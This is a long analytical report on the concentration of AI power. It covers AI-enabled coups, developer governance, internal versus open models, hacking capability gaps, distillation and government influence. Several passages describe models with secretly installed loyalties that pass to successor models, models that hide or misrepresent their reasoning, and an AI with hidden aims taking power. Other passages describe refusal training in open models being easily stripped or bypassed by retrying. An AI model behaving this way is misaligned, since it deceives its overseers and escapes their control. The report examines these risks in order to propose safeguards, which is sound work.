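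Common standards don't have to make every safeguard alike. A rule could require all models to refuse dangerous requests at a certain rate and let each developer decide how to achieve it. A company choosing a model to check its own could also measure which candidate's mistakes differ most from those of its own model, because a model bought from another company may still make similar ones.

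## Could the people who control a leading developer use its AI to seize power?

They might, if AI becomes able to replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose help a coup needs, and if very few people control it. No country has yet automated that much of its army or government, so the case rests more on argument than on evidence. Rival developers with similar AI would be a bigger obstacle to a company executive who wanted to seize power than to a head of state, who can put pressure on all of them.

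### Why a coup needs other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It has three premises:

1. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could replace those others.
3. A very small group may end up controlling that AI.

If all three are true, a few people, or even one, could seize power without winning anyone over, even in an established democracy.

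History suggests that seizing power depends on soldiers' cooperation. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but militaries in mature democracies rarely even attempted one, because soldiers there were loyal to democratic institutions and expected other soldiers to be loyal too. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson used Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why these expectations matter. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most back whoever they think will win. A tenth of an army can therefore carry out a coup if it convinces the rest that everyone else has already accepted the new government.

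Those who seize power also need cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions Ghana, where military rulers gave up power after discontent spread through society. In an executive coup, a sitting leader gradually removes the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. That leader needs officials to carry out each step and a cause that supporters can believe in.

AI could remove these constraints. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock. A leader could use such AI to replace officials who refused an order and to keep essential services running during a general strike.

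### Loyalty and access

Three features of advanced AI could make a coup more likely. One is open loyalty to a leader. An army or government might design its AI to obey the person in charge, which could seem reasonable because that person has legitimate authority. Human soldiers and officials can refuse an order that conflicts with the law, and their reluctance has been an important check on power. It is hard to specify when an AI should refuse, especially in a constitutional crisis where different authorities disagree about what is legal. A government that feared war might also use the AI before anyone had settled when it should refuse.

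A separate danger is that an AI system might appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. Researchers have built simple models that hide their aims, but in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect. Davidson and colleagues expect hidden loyalties to become easier to create once AI does most AI research, because fewer people will see the work. A compromised model could also help build its successors and pass its loyalty on to them. Detection methods will improve too, but nobody knows whether they will improve faster than methods of creating hidden loyalties.

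The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have AI that nobody else can match. They could use it to seize power even if the army and government had no AI of their own. For example, a president might get better legal and political advice than the courts, legislature and opposition combined. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because auditors with weaker AI may not recognise them in a stronger system.

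### How rivals remove exclusive access

Power over AI can become concentrated in one developer that pulls far ahead of the others, or in a few people inside a developer who control what its AI does. Competition mainly helps with the first problem. If another company has AI of similar capability, a legislature can get equally good advice from it, auditors can use it to look for hidden loyalties, and network defenders can use it to find the same flaws an attacker would.

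A rival that is slightly behind may not be close enough to stop the leader from seizing power. Suppose one developer is three months ahead when its AI starts to speed up its research tenfold. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have done research that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Davidson and colleagues add that the leader could extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

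Rivals also have to be independent of the person seeking power. A president who can obtain the best AI from all five leading developers and deny it to everyone else still has exclusive access. Having five suppliers also doesn't prevent open loyalty, because an army could require all of them to build systems that obey the president.

More suppliers can make it easier for a government to find a willing one. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude in early 2026 after a dispute over safeguards. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought its agreement still allowed a broad range of military uses.

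### Who can decide inside each company

Today a developer's employees can limit what its executives do. Many employees use powerful internal models, and they might notice a suspicious project and refuse to work on it. This check will weaken if companies reserve the most dangerous capabilities for a few senior people, or if AI replaces the researchers.

Some of that replacement has begun. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. But Anthropic still had about 5,300 employees in September, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Writing code is only part of deciding what to build, and those employees could still raise the alarm.

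Directors and shareholders are another check, and their power differs greatly between companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, shows that control is divided between two small groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

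Each founder has one vote on how to use this share, so any four can decide. If they can't reach a majority, it is split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The founders' power depends very little on how much of Anthropic they own. Together they hold about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly a tenth of the company, since Lichtenberg puts another block of 847 million shares at about 5 per cent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, but this won't reduce their joint vote. Their special share lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days.

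The trust can restrain the founders only indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to work through the directors it elects. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, founders and employees acting together can also overrule the trust. Anthropic's arrangement therefore makes it hard for one founder to act alone, but is much weaker protection if the founders agree.

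Control is more concentrated at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg alone has about 60 per cent of the votes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote him even if they object to how he uses the company's AI. Elon Musk also has shares with extra votes at SpaceX, which owns the former xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Musk's concentrated power with the arrangement at Anthropic, which divides power among seven people.

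A restructuring in October 2025 gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. An earlier nonprofit board had similar power over OpenAI but found it hard to use. It dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then reinstated him five days later under pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff. Two of the directors who had dismissed him then resigned, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

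The staff had this influence because OpenAI could hardly operate without them. If AI did most of their work, they could not get a dismissed chief executive reinstated or stop one who was abusing the position. The outcome would then depend much more on whose instructions the AI followed, which voting rights don't determine. A board can act against abuse only if it finds out in time.

### The gap between internal and public models

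The most practical sign of exclusive access is the gap between the models a developer's insiders use and those available to everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, said it could find "tens of thousands" of software flaws that even the best human specialists would struggle to find, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

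The debate that followed was partly about who should make such decisions. Keeping Mythos from the public gave selected companies time to repair important software before attackers had similar tools, but it let Anthropic, a private company, choose who could use the model to defend themselves. Anthropic's lead was probably short, because OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of companies.

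Some models may never reach the public. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for programming and other work. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was noticeably better for many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Mythos's predecessor to Mythos. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. OpenAI was less restrictive with its Astra model, planning a broad release but at first limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

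By November the gap between unreleased and public models seemed to have widened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models were far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises the Axios report. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

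An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It also leaves the model with the people best placed to abuse it. The report prompted calls for oversight. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

A developer whose internal models are far ahead of public ones may be only slightly ahead of a rival. Suppose one company's internal model is six months ahead of anything the public can use, and a rival's is five months ahead. The leader's exclusive advantage is then only one month. Outsiders can seldom measure this advantage, because they can't freely test either company's internal models.

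When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. California now requires risk summaries, but these go to a state office rather than the public, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk might not cover a bloodless coup.

### Armies, factories and disobedient AI

A company attempting a coup would face a major physical obstacle, because an AI model in a data centre can't occupy a capital city. The company would need weapons or robots, and building them normally takes many people and a long time. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which might fall below $1 with mass production. But they acknowledge that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

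Davidson and colleagues reply that AI might speed up this progress and do the manufacturing itself, leaving no human workers who could reveal the plan. They also point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Their reply is more convincing for a future with automated factories than for the present. For now, a developer that rents its computers also depends on a cloud company that could cut off its access.

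A head of state faces fewer physical obstacles because they already command an army and a civil service. The main obstacle is the people in those institutions. Davidson says American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law, so a president who wanted to overthrow the Constitution could expect little help from them. But programming military robots to follow the president's instructions might be legal under current law. This protection could therefore shrink as AI replaces staff, even if the laws stay the same.

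AI might also refuse to cooperate with the person attempting the coup. Employees told Axios that some internal models hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations, and it would be dangerous to rely on a model that deceives its developer. Davidson and colleagues agree that people are less likely to use AI that is obviously disobedient. But if the AI hid its own aims, a plotter might trust it, seize power, and later lose that power to the AI.

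### Whether rivals would catch up in time

Recent experience suggests no developer keeps an important capability to itself for long. OpenAI was close behind Anthropic on Mythos, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within four months. If this continues, someone planning a coup would have only a short time before others had comparable AI.

However, the time rivals took to catch up in the past may be a poor guide once AI speeds up its own development. A government could also keep rivals behind by taking over the leading developer and restricting the rest. Catching up helps only if the rival's AI reaches courts, legislators or loyal military commanders before the coup succeeds. A rival that keeps its best model secret may be no use to them.

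### When fear of a coup becomes a pretext

Warnings about coups could help someone seize power. A government might claim that a company's executives had become too powerful, take control of the company's AI, and end up with the exclusive access it had warned about. In three of Davidson and colleagues' fictional scenarios, a government centralises AI development on security grounds and someone with privileged access then seizes power.

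Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government centralises it anyway, they want the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project. A government could still use their warning selectively. Rules that limit what anyone can do with AI are harder to abuse this way than a transfer of control, because they bind officials as well as executives.

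### Safeguards and the number of developers

Some of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would work with a single developer, while others depend on competition.

| Safeguard | How it would help | Does it need several developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | Replaces the check that human refusal provides | No, but a government could switch to a developer without this rule |
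| Record how executives use internal models, and require several people to approve unrestricted access | Makes it harder for one person to misuse AI unseen | No |
| Divide command of military AI among several people | Prevents one person from ordering a coup | No |
| Share strategic capabilities with legislators, auditors and, where safe, the public | Reduces exclusive access | No, but a developer without competitors has less reason to share |
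| Let outside auditors search for hidden loyalties | Could expose AI that secretly serves one person | Partly, because auditors may need a rival's AI to examine the leader's |
| Use AI from several developers to build and monitor military systems | Limits the damage if one developer's AI is compromised | Yes |

A powerful leader might remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues answer that a government can't change a developer's terms of service by itself, and that legislators or other companies might resist losing their share of control. They also expect many would-be plotters to act only if they had an easy chance. Safeguards that a determined leader could remove might still deter these people.

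Contracts are less reliable than this answer suggests, because a government that dislikes one company's terms can look for another supplier. Because developers compete, a company that refuses loses business. A rule against helping with coups would therefore be much stronger if it applied to every developer.

Of the safeguards, buying military AI from several developers depends most directly on how many developers there are, but it can backfire. Davidson says in the interview that a plotter might need secret control of only 10 per cent of AI systems, if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. Suppose an army buys equal numbers of systems from five developers, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of having secretly compromised its systems. If one compromised developer is enough, the chance that a coup is possible is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for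 a single supplier.

The chance is much lower if the other systems, or the people in charge of them, would resist. If a plotter needed the systems of at least three of the five developers, the chance would fall to about 1 in 13,000. That figure assumes the five are independent. If they all used one company's AI to design their systems, a single hidden loyalty could spread to every part of the army.

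## Does open access spread power or spread danger?

Open access spreads both power and danger, but it spreads danger more easily. Someone with a modest budget can use an open model to attack software, whereas competing with a leading developer requires data centres that few companies own. Keeping a model closed mainly delays open access to similar capabilities, because the best open model was only about three months behind the best public one in December 2026.

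### Four levels of access

Each level of access lets outsiders do more with a model and makes the decision to share it harder to reverse.

| Level of access | What people can do | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Only the developer's staff can use the model | Everything |
| Restricted release | Approved customers can use the model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Any customer's access, or the whole model |
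| Public service | Anyone who accepts the terms can send requests, usually for a fee | Any account, any feature or the whole model |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware can run, copy and modify the model in private | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

At the first three levels, the weights stay on servers the developer owns or rents, so the developer can watch for misuse, repair a weak safeguard and cut off a customer. At the fourth level, the developer publishes the weights and has no control over the copies.

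Releasing only a model's weights also falls short of open source, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines as weights plus the training data and code. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which fully disclosed its training data (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). People who download these models can change them but can't rebuild them from scratch.

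### Choosing who gets in

In April 2026 Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos, which it had withheld from the public, to repair their software. The partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

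By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. But Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, far more than the expanded group included.

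Finding flaws proved much faster than fixing them. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, of which 97 (6 per cent) had patches. Most of the flaws did not provide a working way to attack. Krikorian adds that the Firefox team fixed 271 flaws in a single release. A head start is therefore worth much more to a team with enough staff to fix the flaws.

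OpenAI launched its Daybreak programme in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's approach but still carefully controlled. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for authorised attack testing.

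The choice of tier makes a large difference. When OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors what they do and makes them attest that their work is legal. Individuals can apply only for Blue. By late November, under OpenAI's rules, a contract or purchase did not guarantee approval, and customers could not resell their access. The company plans to remove an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its API in February 2027, so approved customers who use it will have to switch to another model.

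### The case for openness

Restricting a model means someone must decide who is trustworthy enough to use it, which gives them power over everyone who wants access. Suppose three companies have the best models and each approves 200 customers. A start-up that wants to compete with one of them may first need permission to use that company's model or a rival's, and both companies would have the same interest in refusing.

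Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warn that if AI stays closed, a few companies could become more powerful than any in the history of capitalism. Two of them, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), argue that the incentives of large technology companies should not dictate the direction of AI. In their view, open release lets academics, start-ups and hobbyists help build and understand AI. Restricting access to prevent misuse can therefore concentrate power.

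Narayanan and Kapoor later added a practical objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They estimate that publicly available capabilities lag the frontier by a few months at most. If limiting access can provide only that much time, they argue, the urgent priority is to make society more resilient to attacks. Restrictions could still be useful, because a few months could matter a great deal to someone repairing a power company's software, but only if the repairs get done.

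Openness also helps outside researchers. With the weights, they can examine the calculations that produce an answer and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. Through a public service, they normally see only the answers, and the developer may change the model halfway through a study. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it depends on access to weights for some of its safety research. Organisations can also run an open model without sending their data to its developer.

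Users of open weights are also safe from a sudden withdrawal of service. Krikorian describes how, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Nobody could have disabled a model running on a customer's own computers in this way. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries worried about losing access may choose Chinese AI instead.

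Open models can also help defenders in an emergency. Hugging Face used them to fight off the attack on its systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

More than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter in favour of open weights by 3 August 2026, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. The number of signatories is weak evidence that open release is safe, because many of the companies have a commercial interest in it. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia benefits when many small builders need chips, and that Meta's open models undercut rivals that charge for theirs.

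### What a developer can't undo

Suppose someone finds a way to make a model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. If the model is available only as a service, the developer can block the method within hours, ban the people who used it and check what they learned. If the weights are public, the developer can release a safer version, but anyone can keep using the old one.

AISI lists monitoring, automatic filters and user bans among the safeguards that require control over access. Models with openly released weights therefore rely mostly on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. People who have the weights can often reverse this easily by training the model further. That would hardly have been necessary in AISI's tests of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few more attempts.

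Other testers have reached somewhat different conclusions about GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the model's safeguards mixed but found that they let it help develop attacks. Any safeguards that did work could still be removed.

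These skills already matter outside simple tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked from published fixes that had not yet reached users, so it did not have to find the flaws itself. Browser makers can respond by delivering fixes faster, which would help against attackers using either open or closed models.

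*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case. This would let developers publish weaker models freely and hold back dangerous ones. But testers would have to anticipate, before release, everything that users might later do to the weights. Holding back a safe model only delays its release, while a developer who publishes a dangerous one cannot recall the weights.

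### A smaller margin for safety

In a 2017 analysis, Nick Bostrom raised a different objection to openness, which would apply even if nobody misused a published model. If a leading developer shares its code and scientific findings, competitors can catch up faster, leaving the leader less time for any safety measure that delays its AI or limits what it can do.

Suppose that making a new system safe takes six months. A developer with a nine-month lead can do the work and still finish first. If openness cuts the lead to four months, the developer has to choose between finishing the safety work and staying ahead. Bostrom still thought that sharing safety methods and being open about a project's goals were plausibly beneficial, because they don't necessarily help anyone build more powerful AI.

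Bostrom was concerned with openness that leaves a small lead, which developers may still compete for. Gan's result that full, immediate publication would end the race doesn't contradict this, because such publication leaves no lead.

His argument applies less directly to the leading companies of 2026, which mostly keep their research and best weights secret. Most open weights come from developers that trail them. A leader deciding whether to pause would probably worry first about its nearest rival with a closed model, which may be closer to catching up than the best open model. Open releases could still put more rivals close behind the leader by giving followers good models to build on.

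### Measuring the gap

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models using the testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka took an open model's score, found the first public closed model that scored at least as well, and counted the days since that closed model's release.

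On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI found a longer gap for hacking. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on its cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put the open model six to seven months behind in October, when Barry published the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

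| Estimate | Open model | What the tests cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best at the time | General ability | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
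| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and dates. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after Epoch AI's October estimate. The gap also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later.

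How far an open model trails the frontier also depends on the subject tested, though not always in the same direction. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Within hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks that each tested a particular skill, but matched one almost seven months old on long simulated attacks against a whole network.

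Public benchmarks can also make an open model look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A developer can train on a public benchmark, deliberately or because the questions are on the web, while a private one is more like a new problem. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz suspected that an earlier Kimi model's benchmark results exaggerated its practical ability, and guessed that it was about six months behind.

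Raschka's estimate also leaves out unreleased closed models. If Claude Fable 5.1's developer had used it internally for two months before releasing it, the three-month gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been five months when measured from the start of internal use.

Judging by Epoch AI's hacking index, Project Glasswing gave defenders with access to Mythos a head start of about six months. Mythos scored 165 on the index in April, and the best open model in October was still slightly below that. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

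### Attacks and precautions so far

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

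Open models evidently helped some of these attackers, but the resold access shows that companies also struggle to keep criminals away from models they control. The attacks provide little evidence about biological weapons, against which there may be no defense equivalent to a software update.

Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the precaution undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

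General skill at programming probably explains much of the rest. Anthropic attributed Mythos's hacking ability to its coding and reasoning, and a developer can't easily remove those without making the model much less useful. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may still be harder to reverse than refusal training, because a user has to teach the model something new. But a determined user could gather that material and train the model on it.

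### Learning from a rival's answers

A company can copy some of the abilities of a rival's model even if the rival keeps the weights secret. One way is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The company might send the rival's service a million programming problems, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. This saves it some of the work of discovering how to solve the problems.

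On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

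American companies disagree about distillation. The July letter on open weights called it an ordinary part of AI development. OpenAI signed the letter, although it had accused DeepSeek of breaching OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. Anthropic, which has made similar accusations against Chinese companies, did not sign. Its chief executive opposes a ban on open weights but wants action against distillation.

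Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude for Kimi K3, but that this is far from a full explanation of the model's performance. Kimi K3 was also unusually large, which would account for many of its gains.

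If distillation is the main reason open models stay close to closed ones, they should fall further behind when leading companies keep their best models to themselves. This may already be happening in hacking, where The Decoder suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results. A closed model that refuses to write an attack gives an imitator little to learn from. Restricted release would then slow the spread of dangerous skills, but it would also strengthen the companies whose models have those skills.

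In July 2026 the US government put sanctions and placement on the Entity List "on the table", according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Companies on that list often can't buy American technology without a licence. These measures might slow the development of future Chinese models, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Having the weights without the chips

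Many people who can download a leading open model can't run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup has at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. For someone with a single server, the practical gap is much longer than four months.

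Renting solves part of this problem. Several cloud companies can offer the same open model, so a customer can move if one of them raises its prices or ends the service. This takes power away from the developer, but less from the owners of computing power, because the customer still has to rent from one of them. Akimitsu cites research arguing that talk of "open" models obscures how concentrated chips and cloud computing remain. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

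The amount of computing power an organisation has matters because many uses of AI depend on running it at scale. A university with 64 suitable chips could run one copy of Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, enough to run about 27,000 copies if all of them were used this way. Both could find a flaw in a browser, but only OpenAI could put thousands of copies to work on research, or on replacing the staff of a large organisation.

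Open weights can help a small group do serious damage without making it as powerful as a large company. They also give defenders, universities and smaller countries a capable model that nobody can switch off, but not the means to make the next one. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, everyone with Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it, but they would have to wait for another company with enough chips to publish a better model.

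## How do governments gain influence through contracts, money and ownership?

Governments gain influence mainly by offering developers things they would not want to lose, such as a contract, a faster export licence or public money. By December 2026 the US government owned stakes in dozens of companies, but there was no public report that it owned any part of OpenAI or Anthropic. Shareholdings were a poor guide to influence. The government's stake in Intel did not give it a board seat. President Trump helped Nvidia's chief executive return to his job even though the government owned no part of Nvidia.

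### Control by degrees

In 2024 the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke used the term "soft nationalisation" for governments gradually gaining control over private developers without taking them over outright. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had predicted that the United States would gather all frontier research into a new Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke thought this unlikely because several of the companies were worth more than $1 trillion, their AI laboratories were closely integrated with the rest of their business, and officials would worry about losing the benefits of competition. They also thought the government could get most of what it wanted more cheaply without a takeover.

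They expected the government to add one lever of control after another as its fears about national security grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. Some of the levers they listed are much harder for a developer to refuse than others.

| How strongly it binds | Examples | What happens if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly | Research grants, one-off contracts | It goes without some money |
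| Moderately | Contracts, subsidies or sites that the developer has come to depend on | It loses business or time that it may not be able to replace |
| Strongly | Licences for training, release or export, and compulsory inspections | It can't legally go ahead |
| Most strongly | Veto rights, control of the board, majority ownership | The government can overrule or replace the managers |

A small shareholding without votes would belong in the top row, even though it is a form of ownership.

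### Contracts and building sites

In May 2026 the US Defense Department made AI agreements with eight companies. The agreements give each company a customer, but they also give the department more bargaining power, because it can drop one supplier and still have seven. OpenAI had already stepped in as a supplier when the department had a dispute with Anthropic.

Contract money alone is unlikely to sway the largest developers. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so a $200 million contract would have added less than half a per cent. A military contract probably matters more for its other benefits, such as access to officials and a reputation that helps win other government work. A smaller developer might depend on the money.

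Government help with energy and sites saves developers time. If a government helps one developer get permits and a grid connection for its data centre in six months while another waits two years, the first gains 18 months of extra computing power. The government's influence is greatest before construction starts. Once the data centre is running, officials have much less to withhold, whereas a department can decline to renew a contract every few years.

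### Export promotion and "national champions"

A national champion is a company that a government backs against foreign competitors. In November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would give this status to more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*).

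The American AI Exports Program promotes complete packages of American chips, models and applications to foreign buyers. The Commerce Department received 78 applications and chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms that include Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The chosen groups get government support but no guaranteed sales. That support can include priority in export licence reviews, better access to federal credit and direct lobbying of foreign governments, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

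The conditions affect what companies build and who may own them. Packages must exclude Chinese technology at every main layer, and Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that supplies the model, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). A company whose product runs on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, would probably have to switch to a weaker American one. The Commerce Secretary also decides whether each proposal serves the national interest, a loose test that gives the department considerable discretion.

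The same department runs the licensing system in which it offers priority. Its rule of 19 November extended licence requirements for advanced chips to countries including Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, with some exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The department had security reasons for the rule, since Chinese companies were renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. But priority is more valuable when more sales need a licence, so a company that relies on quick licences now has more reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant them.

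### A share of chip sales

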